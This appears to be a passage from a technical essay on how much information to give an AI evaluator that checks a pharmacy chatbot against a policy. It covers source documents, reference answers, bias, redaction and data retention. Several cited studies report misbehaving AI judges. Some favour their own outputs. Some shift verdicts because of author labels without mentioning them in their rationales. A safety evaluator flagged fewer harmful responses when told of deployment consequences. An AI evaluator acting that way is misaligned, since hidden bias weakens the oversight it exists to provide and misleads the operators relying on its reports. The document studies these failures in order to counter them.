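The user prompt is only one of many things an operator can show an evaluator or withhold from it. In blind evaluation the operator withholds one named piece of information, and in informed evaluation the same evaluator receives it. A result about "blind" evaluators therefore means little until one knows what was missing. It could be any of these:

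- Source material: documents that the output has to agree with, or system instructions that the chatbot has to follow. For the pharmacy, this includes the text of the medicine label.
- A reference answer: an answer that someone has already approved, such as a pharmacist's model reply.
- Identity: the name of the model that wrote the output, or other details about its author.
- Other opinions: the verdicts or comments of other evaluators or people.
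- The expected label: the verdict that a reviewer has already given on this output.
- Consequences: what will happen because of the verdict, such as retraining the chatbot.

An evaluator can be blind in one of these senses and informed in the rest. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, compare blinding an evaluator to clinical trials, which often don't tell the assessing clinicians which treatment each patient received, because their expectations could affect the assessment. The clinicians still examine the patient. Hiding the model's name from the pharmacy's evaluator is like this, but hiding the medicine label is more like preventing the clinicians from examining the patient.

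### Separating evidence from bias

One way to decide whether the evaluator needs a piece of information is to change only that piece and check whether the policy would then require a different verdict. Suppose the chatbot writes, "The label on your box reads: one tablet twice a day." Rule 2 permits this answer if the label does read that way, but if the label says once a day, the chatbot has misquoted it and broken rule 1. The evaluator therefore needs the label. It doesn't need the name of the model that wrote the answer, because rule 1 forbids personal doses whichever model gives them.

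Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, state a similar condition mathematically. Let *a*(*y*, *w*) be the correct verdict on output *y* in situation *w*, and let *h*(*w*) be what the evaluator learns about the situation. This information is adequate if

*h*(*w*) = *h*(*w*′) implies *a*(*y*, *w*) = *a*(*y*, *w*′) for every output *y*.

The operator can safely hide any detail that never determines whether an output violates the policy. The user's question doesn't qualify when the output is "Yes, you can take two of those every four hours", because whether that answer complies can depend on what the user asked.

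Whether the evaluator should be told a user's verified profession depends on the policy. Under the pharmacy's four rules, the profession never changes the correct verdict, because rule 1 makes no exception for doctors. Telling the evaluator that the customer is a doctor could only make it more likely to pass a violation. But suppose the pharmacy adds a fifth rule: "As an exception to rule 1, the chatbot may discuss doses with verified health professionals." The answer "Take two tablets" is now compliant if the customer is a verified doctor and a violation otherwise, so the evaluator needs this information. A customer who merely writes "I'm a nurse" doesn't meet the new rule, so the pharmacy's software has to supply the result of its own check. "Verified professional: yes" is enough, without the customer's name or employer.

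System instructions usually contain some material the evaluator needs and some it doesn't. The pharmacy's instructions to its chatbot might include the text of the label, which the evaluator needs, and a request to sound cheerful. The evaluator doesn't need that request, because a gloomy answer may disobey the instructions without breaking the policy.

Information that the evaluator doesn't need for applying the policy can still help it guess whether an output breaks it. Suppose model A breaks the policy in 1% of its outputs and model B in 5%, and an output contains a phrase that is 30 times as common in violations as in compliant outputs. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a violation is about 23% if A wrote the output and 61% if B did. An evaluator that knew which model wrote the output might pass it if it came from A and flag it if it came from B. This might reduce its mistakes overall,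 but it would be applying the same policy differently to the two models. If the operator were comparing A with B, the results would reflect the evaluator's prior expectation that B does worse, and the operator could mistake that expectation for a finding.

The expected label may predict the correct verdict better than any other information, but only because someone has already evaluated the output. An evaluator that copies the label will agree perfectly with the reviewers, and the operator will learn nothing about how it handles new outputs. In OpenAI's 2023 procedure, GPT-4 therefore labelled the examples without seeing the experts' answers. The operator can still show the evaluator labelled examples of other outputs, since these help to explain the policy.

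### The same evaluator with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues used seven public datasets to measure how much worse an evaluator performs without the material an output had to comply with. They added or removed this material while keeping the model and the rest of the prompt the same.

In one example, a user wanted to know what people typically pay to build an extra storey onto their home, and a chatbot replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't give the cost. An evaluator that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same evaluator also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

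The clearest results come from 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Kumar and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims flagged and the share of supported claims passed. Guessing scores 0.5. Without the document, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.565 and 0.587. With it, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795. The choice of model mattered far less than access to the document, even though Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini. Newer models may have learned more in training, but any model still has to be given details such as what is printed on a particular customer's box.

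Much of the benefit came from fewer false alarms. On 632 sentences from news summaries, Gemini without the article flagged 93% of the incorrect sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences, but it caught slightly fewer of the incorrect ones.

The benefit depended on where the evidence was. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 types of error by how much of the evidence lay outside the output. The source raised recall by an average of 0.21 for errors whose evidence was entirely outside the output, and lowered it by 0.10 for errors visible in the output. Excluding two translation datasets, in which the source made the evaluator miss more errors, weakens the relationship. By analogy, the label should help the pharmacy's evaluator apply rule 2 but not rule 3.

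#### How much of the source to show

Gemini raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer with no source, and 20.9 when it received a source that belonged to a different question. With the wrong source it also found more of the real errors, apparently because it flagged more of everything. Adding ten irrelevant documents to the right source did much less damage, lowering recall by five points. The pharmacy should therefore worry more about attaching the wrong medicine's label than about attaching too many pages.

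The evaluator also needed little of the source. When it saw only the three sentences closest to each claim, 11% of the text, it kept 98% of its recall (0.908 compared with 0.927), though false alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Asking it to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint reduced false alarms to 2.88 and lowered recall by only half a point.

Kumar and colleagues also used 166 answers to test every combination of showing or hiding the question, the source and a statement of the requirements. Showing the source accounted for the entire 0.322 improvement in recall. Stating the requirements reduced false alarms the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer, and showing the question helped with neither. The case for showing the user prompt under rule 1 still holds despite this result, because an evaluator can usually tell whether an answer contradicts a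 passage without seeing the question, but often needs the question to tell what "those" refers to.

#### How far the results apply to policies

The recall figures are less secure than the main result because they depend on a small language model that decided whether each complaint matched an error people had marked. By this method, giving the evaluator the source raised recall from 65% to 91% on a sample of 400 answers, but a stricter way of matching complaints to errors showed no improvement. The results for the 1,100 claims don't have this problem, because the evaluator labelled each claim as supported or unsupported.

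Most of the quantitative predictions that Kumar and colleagues derived from their theory, which treats an evaluator as a device for regulating a system, also failed. They recorded 83 specific predictions before the relevant experiments and tested 81. The results went in the predicted direction for 50 of these but met the preset thresholds for only 32. The gap between blind and informed evaluators was among the predictions that held up, so the measurements are more useful than the theory.

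The seven datasets mainly test factual grounding and instruction following, and none tests a safety policy, so applying the results to the pharmacy is an inference. The inference is strong for rule 2, because checking a quotation against a label is a grounding task. It is weaker for rule 4, where the evaluator must recognise a description of an overdose and no document contains the answer.

### Reference answers

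An operator who already has an approved answer can show it to the evaluator instead of the source, but this works well only if there is essentially one acceptable answer.

News articles have many acceptable summaries. When Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini a correct human-written summary instead of the article, its balanced accuracy was 0.552, no better than the 0.565 it achieved with neither. Giving it the article alone raised precision from 0.544 to 0.739, but adding the summary lowered precision to 0.579, which removed 82% of the gain. This is probably because a correct sentence looks unsupported if it mentions something the reference summary leaves out.

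The result was the opposite for 500 factual questions that each had one correct answer. Gemini scored 0.645 with neither the reference nor the source, 0.852 with the source and 0.919 with the reference. It also scored higher with both than with the source alone. Kumar and colleagues ran this test after their planned experiments, but two repetitions gave nearly the same figures.

Guerra and colleagues likewise found that evaluators rating the truthfulness of answers from 1 to 5 distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones much better when they were given the correct answer as a reference. The average gap between the ratings of correct and incorrect answers grew from 1.59 points to 3.30. Part of this improvement is trivial, because the correct answers they rated were the same texts as the references. The drop in the average rating of incorrect answers, from 2.32 to 1.60, is more informative.

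For the pharmacy, a reference reply is useful when a customer asks what the label says, but under rule 4 it could cause false alarms. If the pharmacist's reference reply is "Call an ambulance now", the evaluator might flag "Go straight to the nearest emergency department", even though that also directs the customer to emergency help. It would be better to tell the evaluator what every acceptable reply must contain.

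### When a chatbot acts on a blind evaluator's reports

Missing information can do more damage when a chatbot revises its answers in response to the evaluator's criticism. Kumar and colleagues tested this on three tasks and scored the revised answers without a language model, so an evaluator could not approve the results of its own bad advice. The table shows the share of constraints met or answers correct after one round of revision, with Gemini as the evaluator.

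| | Instruction following | Factual questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind evaluator's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Informed evaluator's report | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Error-free report from the scoring program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The instruction-following test used 1,080 responses with 1,664 constraints that a program could check, such as limits on length. The blind evaluator saw only the response. Acting on its reports, the models that had written the responses fixed 90 violations and broke 331 constraints they had previously met. When told only to revise, they fixed 98 violations and broke 56 constraints. The blind reports therefore didn't help the models find their mistakes, and they caused many new ones. In a smaller test with three rounds, the share of constraints met fell each round, from 85.1%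 to 73.1%, then 70.6%, then 68.3%.

A policy evaluator would normally have more information than this, since it would at least have the rules. In a follow-up test closer to a real deployment, the evaluator saw the user's request but not the constraints, as if those were in separate system instructions. The share of constraints met still fell by eight points. An operator could create a similar problem by giving the evaluator a policy without its exceptions.

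The results for the other tasks are more mixed. On factual questions, blind reports did about as much harm as a bare instruction to revise. On arithmetic, the bare instruction did far more harm, probably because it prompted the model to change correct solutions. Informed reports didn't always help, as Gemini's slightly lowered the arithmetic score. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini, blind reports again lowered the score on all three tasks, while informed reports raised it by 5.7 to 15.7 points.

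If the pharmacy's evaluator can't see the label, it may object to a correct quotation, and the chatbot may then delete the only dose that rule 2 allows it to give. The pharmacy should therefore test whether revisions improve the chatbot's answers before automating them.

### Other evaluators' opinions

An evaluator may also see others' opinions of the output, for instance when several models discuss a case before giving their verdicts. Guerra and colleagues tested whether such opinions change an evaluator's judgment. They had six language models rate the same answers with and without the views of six invented people. These people all supported the correct answer, all supported the same wrong answer, or were evenly split.

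The evaluators reacted in opposite directions. Guerra and colleagues estimated a coefficient for each evaluator. It is positive if the evaluator's ratings rose when the whole group was right and fell when the whole group was wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the coefficient was +0.64 for Mistral-7B, −0.33 for Gemma-2-9B, −0.24 for Llama-3.1-8B and about zero for Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini had smaller negative coefficients. The average for the first four models is almost zero, so reporting only the average would have hidden the effect. A negative coefficient doesn't show that an evaluator disagreed with the group, because the calculation doesn't include whether the answer matched the group's view.

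Most of these models are small or old, and they were rating truthfulness, so the effect sizes may not carry over to a current policy evaluator. There is also a statistical reason to hide other evaluators' verdicts. If three evaluators are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, their majority verdict is right 97.2% of the time, but if two of them copy the third, it is right only 90% of the time.

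Other people's comments can contain evidence as well as opinions. A comment such as "the label says once a day" gives the evaluator a fact to check, unlike "I think this is a violation." The pharmacy can pass on the fact, with the label, and leave out the opinion. Alternatively, as Guerra and colleagues suggest, the evaluator can judge the answer blind first, then read the comments and report whether they change its rating.

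### Who wrote the output

Labels describing an output's author can change an evaluator's verdict without appearing in the reasons it gives. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories, and asked them to choose the better response in each pair and justify the choice. They attached invented labels to the responses, then swapped the labels and measured the change in how often each model chose the first response.

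For stories, swapping the labels "human" and "LLM" changed this rate by 16 points for GPT-4o and 45 points for Gemma-3-27B. No model mentioned these labels in more than 2% of its rationales on either dataset. GPT-4o also preferred factual explanations supposedly written in 2025 to those from 1950, with a shift of 30 points, and never mentioned the date. A date can be a reasonable ground for preferring a factual explanation, so this shift isn't necessarily pure bias, but readers still couldn't see it from the rationales.

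Gender and ethnicity labels produced only small, inconsistent shifts, and some models openly mentioned other labels. Qwen3-235B referred to the author's education in 76% of its rationales for factual explanations. The evaluators are also old models that were choosing between responses, so they may be easier to sway than an evaluator applying a clear rule. Even so, swapping the labels and comparing the verdicts is a much better test for this kind of bias than reading rationales.

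#### Hiding the model's name

Hiding the model's name does little to stop an evaluator from favouring its own outputs. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 clinical questions from physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models placed it. GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own answers almost three positions higher.

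On 200 of the questions, the researchers also revealed the names. The models' average preference for their own answers fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15, so they evidently didn't need names to favour them. They may have been responding to familiar style, formatting or reasoning. The physicians' review was still incomplete, so the study shows that the models disagreed about their own answers but not which of them was right.

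In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 and then rate one another's choices, so there was no distinctive writing to recognise. Without labels, the models showed no overall preference for their own choices once the researchers accounted for quality and strictness. This analysis excluded two models that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores.

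The researchers then labelled choices of similar quality either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. All ten models gave higher scores to choices labelled as their own, by an average of about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and whether the label was true made almost no difference.

A real model name can also influence ratings through its reputation. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Claude's ratings of its own outputs fell by 28 points when those outputs were labeled "Gemini". Names can reach the evaluator through metadata as well. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that author labels in file names caused a small general bias, and often larger effects that varied with context. It recommends scrambling metadata before evaluation.

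The pharmacy should therefore remove names and labels but not assume that this makes the evaluator impartial. If its chatbot is built on a GPT model, the pharmacy could use an evaluator from another company or compare verdicts from several model families.

### What the verdict will cause

Telling an evaluator what its verdict will cause can also change that verdict. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three models judge the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions. One set mentioned no consequences. Another said that models with low scores would be retrained, a third that they would be shut down permanently, and a fourth that models with high scores would be deployed to millions of users.

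On the two safety benchmarks, the largest effect was for subtly harmful responses to HarmBench requests. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% of them when the instructions mentioned no consequences, but only 23.3% when they mentioned deployment to millions of users. One might have expected this warning to make the model stricter. A keyword search of the model's reasoning found no reference to any of the warnings.

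Most effects were much smaller. The detailed results for the safety benchmarks imply an average fall of less than three points for every combination of evaluator and warning. On the other safety benchmark, WildGuard, the deployment warning made DeepSeek-R1 flag slightly more of the subtly harmful responses. On general questions unrelated to safety, the shutdown warning made DeepSeek-V3 flag refusals more often (66.3% compared with 55.0%). Mentioning consequences can change verdicts, but it doesn't always make evaluators more lenient.

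The consequences of a verdict don't affect whether the output broke the policy, so the evaluator doesn't need to know them. If blocking a harmless answer would have bad consequences, the pharmacy can require stronger evidence before it blocks anything. But some policies depend on the possible consequences of the output itself. To apply a rule against advice that could injure a customer, the evaluator has to consider what the customer might do with the advice.

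### What to show and what to withhold

An operator can test any of these effects by running the evaluator on the same outputs with and without the information. Some verdicts may change by chance, so the operator should also repeat the evaluation unchanged. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that 21.2% of an evaluator's comparisons between two models changed on an identical rerun. The two models were closely matched, which made changes more likely. A yes-or-no verdict under a clear rule may well be more stable.

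The direction of verdict changes matters as much as their number. Suppose 40 of 1,000 verdicts change on an identical rerun, 20 in each direction. If adding a label changes 44 verdicts, 40 of them from "violation" to "no violation", the label is probably making the evaluator more lenient, even though the number of changes has hardly risen.

The recommendations below assume that the operator wants the evaluator to apply a fixed policy in the same way to every output.

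| Information | Show it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | Yes, if a rule depends on them, and preferably only the relevant part | Kumar and colleagues found large gains on factual grounding; applying this to safety policies is an inference |
| System instructions | Only the parts that a rule depends on | In Kumar and colleagues' follow-up test, hiding the constraints made revised answers worse |
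| Reference answer | Only if there is essentially one acceptable answer | Kumar and colleagues found that it helped with factual questions and hurt with summaries |
| User's verified profession | Only if the policy makes an exception for it | This follows from the wording of the policy |
| Name of the model that wrote the output | No | Chae and colleagues found that labels alone changed scores; Ansari and colleagues found that self-preference persists without names |
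| Other details about the author | No, unless a rule refers to them | Marioriyad and colleagues found shifts that rationales rarely mentioned, though in older models |
| Other evaluators' opinions | No, but pass on facts that the evaluator can check | Guerra and colleagues found that evaluators reacted in opposite directions |
| Expected label | No | An evaluator that can copy the answer reveals nothing about its own accuracy |
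| Consequences of the verdict | No | Gupta and colleagues found changes of up to 9.8 points on safety benchmarks, but much smaller ones on average |

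## What an evaluator can reveal about users and about the policy

Suppose a customer writes to the pharmacy's chatbot, "This is Ruth Lane. I'm ten weeks pregnant and I take sertraline. Can I have ibuprofen for a headache?" The chatbot answers, "Since you're ten weeks pregnant and taking sertraline, Mrs Lane, please speak to our pharmacist before you take ibuprofen." The answer complies with the policy because it gives no dose and tells her nothing about herself that she didn't already know. But checking it may share her medical details with companies she has never heard of.

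The table follows her message through one evaluation, assuming that outside companies host both the chatbot's model and the evaluator.

| Step | Who gains access | What they may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to chatbot | The pharmacy and the company that hosts the chatbot's model | The message and the answer |
| Chatbot to evaluator | The company that hosts the evaluator | The answer, the policy and anything else the pharmacy supplies |
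| Evaluator to logs | The pharmacy's engineers and the host's safety systems | The same material with the verdict and rationale |
| Logs to human reviewers | The pharmacists who check flagged answers, and sometimes the host's staff | Labels and comments on the answer |
| Logs to test sets | Anyone who tests or supplies a later evaluator | The answer and its correct verdict, for as long as the test is in use |

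OpenAI says in its API documentation that it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and that these may contain prompts, responses and the results of its own classifiers. This applies to its Decisions API, but OpenAI keeps no data from the older moderation endpoint. Test sets can last much longer, because OpenAI keeps material in its evaluation service until the customer deletes it and doesn't offer zero retention there.

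Three kinds of leak can occur along this path: personal data can reach the evaluator, it can leave the evaluator through rationales and logs, and confidential policy text or thresholds can be exposed. A safeguard against one may not prevent the others. If the pharmacy runs the evaluator on its own computers, no second company learns of Mrs Lane's pregnancy, but every engineer who reads the logs can still learn of it from a rationale.

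### Why withholding the prompt protects so little

If the pharmacy withholds Mrs Lane's message and shows the evaluator only the answer, the evaluator still sees her name, her pregnancy and her medicine, but not her headache. An answer can also reveal something about the customer without repeating their words. For example, "Call an ambulance now and take the empty packet with you" makes it fairly clear that someone has taken too much medicine.

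The pharmacy could tell the chatbot not to repeat personal details, but this would make some answers harder to judge. If the chatbot names the medicine whenever it mentions an amount, the evaluator can often apply rule 1 without the prompt, but the answer then shows what the customer takes. The pharmacy therefore has to protect the output as well as the prompt.

### Running the evaluator locally

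The pharmacy can keep its customers' messages from a second company by running the evaluator on its own machines. This requires an open-weight model, which anyone can download, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, whose licence permits this use. The pharmacy would have to pay for suitable hardware and would probably lose some accuracy, since these models did much worse than the best hosted ones on *SafePyramid*'s policies with exceptions. If an outside company hosts the chatbot, that company still receives Mrs Lane's message.

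Cryptography could in principle let an outside evaluator judge text that its host can't read. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing time for running a language model on fully encrypted text at 10,000 to 100,000 times the normal amount. At that rate, an evaluation that normally takes a fifth of a second would take at least half an hour. A more practical option is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that shows the customer which code it is running. The evaluator reads the full text there, so accuracy doesn't suffer, but the pharmacy has to trust the maker of the hardware.

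### Removing personal details

Redaction software finds personal details, such as names and phone numbers, and replaces them with placeholders. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compared four designs on a sample task of turning résumés into profiles. Patterns that match the form of an email address or phone number caught 88.9% of the personal data but missed every name they had not been given in advance. The three designs that used a model to recognise names caught all of it, and the fastest of them typically took about 13 milliseconds.

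Such software has much more trouble with text that identifies someone by description. "The woman who runs the bakery opposite you and had twins in May" contains no name to remove, but the pharmacy's staff would know at once who she is. Agyemang and colleagues tested several methods on invented texts, including 500 full of ordinary personal data and 200 that identified people or organisations only indirectly. The table shows the share of sensitive details that remained, at least in part, in the text sent to an outside model.

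| Method | Ordinary personal data | Indirect identification |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 81.2% | 100% |
| Patterns and name recognition | 15.3% | 95.0% |
| The same, then rewriting by a local model | 13.9% | 94.1% |
| Answering locally where possible, no redaction | 6.3% | 46.8% |
| Local answers, redaction and rewriting | 0.6% | 43.6% |

For indirect identification, nearly all the protection came from answering locally. A small local model handled about half of the requests, so their text never left the computer. Redacting and rewriting the rest lowered the leak rate only from 46.8% to 43.6%. These figures may overstate the risk, because a surviving fragment of four characters counted as a leak. No description survived word for word with all three methods combined.

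Redaction can also remove too much. Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026), in *RedacBench*, had models redact 514 texts, mostly company and government emails, under written policies on what to keep confidential. They listed 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from the originals and checked which ones a reader could still infer after redaction. GPT-5-mini, the best model at removing sensitive facts, removed 80.9% of them by rewriting each text twice, but preserved only 37.6% of the harmless facts. Masking individual words and phrases preserved 73% to 85% of the harmless facts, depending on the model, but removed only 36% to 52% of the sensitive ones.

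#### Deciding what the evaluator needs

A detail that is sensitive in one task may be essential in another. Huang, Cao and Yang (2026) give the example of a peanut allergy, which a model needs to take into account when it suggests snacks for a hike but not when it writes a program to rename files. Software that removes details by type can't make this distinction. Their paper, *Need to Know*, proposes passing on a detail only if the task requires it. By that test, the pharmacy's evaluator may need the number of tablets a customer has swallowed, because of rule 4, but none of the four rules requires information about Mrs Lane's pregnancy.

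Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, turn this idea into a search problem. Each sensitive detail in a message *x* can stay, become more general ("New York" becomes "a city in the U.S."), or disappear. Write *τ*(*x*) for the edited message and *F* for the model that answers it. The aim is to

maximise privacy(*τ*(*x*)) subject to usefulness(*F*(*τ*(*x*))) ≥ *γ*,

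where *γ* is the lowest acceptable usefulness. The search starts with the most heavily edited version and restores details step by step until the answer is good enough.

For GPT-5, 85.7% of the sensitive details in messages from real conversations were unnecessary, and another 8.6% were needed only in general form. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, only 19.3% were unnecessary. If evaluators behave similarly, a small one will need more of the original text, though this matters less when the pharmacy runs the evaluator locally.

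The search requires many calls to the model, so it is too slow for live use. Zhou and colleagues therefore asked models to predict which details they could do without. The models did this badly and tended to generalise details that they could have removed. The pharmacy shouldn't rely on the evaluator to determine how much detail an evaluation requires.

A stricter option is to pass on only a short description of the request. A small local model could read Mrs Lane's message and send the evaluator two facts: "The customer takes a prescription medicine. The customer does not describe an overdose." This reveals far less than the message, but the evaluator can't correct the local model's mistakes. If the local model recognises 95% of overdose descriptions, and the evaluator catches 90% of the rule 4 violations among those, recall on rule 4 falls to about 86%. The pharmacy would still have to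 redact the chatbot's answer.

#### How redaction could change a verdict

These results all measure protection or the usefulness of text and answers. No published study appears to measure how redaction changes verdicts under a written policy. The nearest measurement is from *Textwash* (2022), where anonymising texts lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy only from 92.82% to 91.98%. That is weak evidence about policy verdicts, because sentiment rarely depends on a name or a number, while rules 1 and 4 may depend on those details.

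Removing a sensitive detail from a prompt probably affects the answer differently than replacing it. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) edited 384 prompts that each contained five sensitive statements, and had a separate model score the answers. When users wanted a specific task done, replacing health details with invented ones scored 14 points lower than removing them, because the answering model relied on the false information. When users wanted a personal conversation, replacement scored slightly higher.

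An evaluator could be misled in the same way. If the software replaces "sertraline" with "ibuprofen", an answer that gives a dose may seem to comply with rule 1. Replacing "sertraline" with "a prescription medicine" hides the diagnosis but still shows that the medicine needs a prescription, which is the fact rule 1 depends on.

Names pose a different problem for rule 3. The guard in *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, replaces names with placeholders such as "[PERSON]". If the chatbot writes "[PERSON]'s insulin is ready", the evaluator can't determine whether the message addresses the customer or reveals someone else's prescription. Agyemang and colleagues number their placeholders and give repeated names the same number. An evaluator that also has the redacted prompt can then distinguish the person in the answer from the person who asked.

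Removing one detail may also achieve little if another implies it. Liu and colleagues give the example of the word "student", which still suggests studying after the software has deleted any mention of studying. Deleting "pregnant" from Mrs Lane's message would not help if she also mentioned her midwife.

The pharmacy can measure how redaction affects the verdicts by running its evaluator on redacted and unredacted versions of the same cases. It should also compare both sets of verdicts with a pharmacist's, because the evaluator could make the same mistakes on both versions. It can use invented conversations so that the test doesn't expose the data that redaction is meant to protect.

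### Personal data in rationales and logs

An evaluator can copy a user's personal details into its explanation. If a chatbot told a user what dose of a medicine to take, the evaluator might write, "The answer recommends two tablets to Ruth Lane, who is pregnant." Deleting her original message would not delete that sentence.

Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, measured how often six language models disclosed 11 types of invented personal details from their prompts, such as names and credit card numbers. The models disclosed them in 52.3% of tests when answering directly and in 86.3% when asked to reason step by step. Llama 3.3 disclosed email addresses in 1% of direct answers and in every test with reasoning. However, each prompt asked for the detail, so these rates don't show how often an evaluator would mention a customer's name without being asked.

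The researchers also tested filters that look for personal data in the models' text. Their measures included recall and a version of F1 that gives a credit card number nine times as much weight as a name.

| Filter | Recall | Risk-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 0.414 | 0.632 |
| Small trained classifier | 0.321 | 0.310 |
| GLiNER2 (finds names and similar details) | 0.560 | 0.841 |
| o4-mini | 0.492 | 0.682 |
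| Claude Opus | 0.848 | 0.741 |

Claude Opus found the most personal data, while GLiNER2 was better at protecting the most dangerous kinds. No filter was reliable on every model's text. On reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus had a risk-weighted F1 of only 0.256, and the best filter, which used simple patterns, reached 0.637.

A language model used as a filter can become another source of leaks. While developing their filter, Ahrend and colleagues found that the model repeated its instructions and wrote more than it needed to. They fixed this by forbidding repetition and specifying a strict output format.

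The pharmacy can do the same by asking for a verdict without a rationale. The cost is that reviewers can't see why the evaluator flagged an answer, and a customer who complains can't get an explanation. A useful compromise is to return the number of the rule and the number of the sentence that breaks it:

```
{"violation": 1, "rule_ids": [1], "sentence": 2}
```

The log contains no quotation, but a pharmacist can look up the sentence as long as the pharmacy still has the answer. If the evaluator writes its reasoning in a separate channel, as gpt-oss-safeguard does, the pharmacy also has to keep that reasoning out of the logs.

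Even this short record can be sensitive. A violation of rule 4 means the customer described an overdose, so a log entry that links the verdict to an account number contains health information. If the pharmacy only wants to know how often the chatbot breaks each rule, it should store the verdicts without account numbers.

### Data minimisation and retention

The data minimisation principle in Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. Because the data must be adequate, the evaluator has to see enough to do its job. If the purpose is to check rule 4, hiding every description of an overdose would defeat it. Sending Mrs Lane's name is much harder to justify, since no rule requires it. Under Article 5(1)(e), an operator may keep data that identifies people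 only for as long as the purpose requires.

AI companies often keep a conversation for longer if an automated check flags it. According to *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic normally removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. If its safety systems have flagged the chat as a violation of its usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. It gives the same periods for its commercial products. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in Anthropic's privacy policy that lets the company use flagged conversations to improve its models even if the user has opted out of training. OpenAI says its staff may review flagged content.

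False alarms therefore reduce users' privacy. If the pharmacy kept every flagged conversation for two years and had staff read it, most of those conversations would contain no violation, because most of its evaluator's flags are wrong. Raising the evaluator's precision would protect the customers in those conversations without any redaction.

#### The 2026 dispute over retention

Businesses that handle sensitive data often negotiate "zero data retention", under which the AI company discards prompts and responses after processing them. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks become visible only when safety systems can compare many requests, so the company has to keep the text for 30 days. By default no employee can read it. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved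 reviewers may read it, and a log they can't alter records each access.

Many customers in regulated industries objected. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft and others restricted their internal use of the models. Anthropic and OpenAI then looked for ways to find patterns across requests without holding readable text themselves. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced Private Safety Processing in August. Under this system, automated tools analyse text that the customer stores or encrypts with its own keys, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material are an exception, because US law requires OpenAI to report them.

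Anthropic followed in September with *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which describes a system that sends flags to the customer, requires no review by Anthropic's staff, and can keep the data in the customer's own cloud account. The system was due to reach customers in phases from the autumn. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible organisations can use Claude Fable 5.2 with zero retention for their own internal business applications, so a chatbot that serves a pharmacy's customers might not qualify.

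These systems make false alarms harder for the AI company to correct. If OpenAI's staff can't read a flagged conversation, they can't see that the flag was a mistake unless the customer chooses to share the text. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, lists appeals among their challenges. The scheme's protection also doesn't extend to consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

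The pharmacy's own evaluator judges one answer at a time, so the argument for keeping text to detect patterns hardly applies to it. The pharmacy could delete compliant answers soon after the verdict and keep flagged ones until a pharmacist has reviewed them. But it could not then investigate a complaint about a deleted answer, so it might reasonably keep everything for a few weeks. It should also ask each host what "zero retention" covers. Willing advises buyers to ask about metadata and safety signals as well as prompts and responses.

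### Publishing the policy or keeping it secret

A published policy lets users know the rules and challenge a verdict. If the chatbot refuses to discuss a dose, a customer who knows about rule 2 can point out that the question was only about the printed label. Publication also lets outsiders find badly written rules. The case for secrecy is that people who know the exact rules can look for ways around them, and that some policies contain hazardous detail. For example, a policy on dangerous chemicals may have to specify which information the evaluator should block, and that description could help someone planning harm.

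How much secrecy helps depends on what the rule says. Rule 1 directly forbids what the pharmacy wants to prevent. A customer gains little from knowing the rule, because an answer that complies contains no personal dose. A rule that uses a convenient sign of harm is easier to exploit. If the pharmacy flagged any request for more than 30 tablets of a medicine that people misuse, a person who knew the limit could avoid the flag by asking for 30. The pharmacy could publish the four rules and the general ban on supplying medicines for misuse, but keep the number private.

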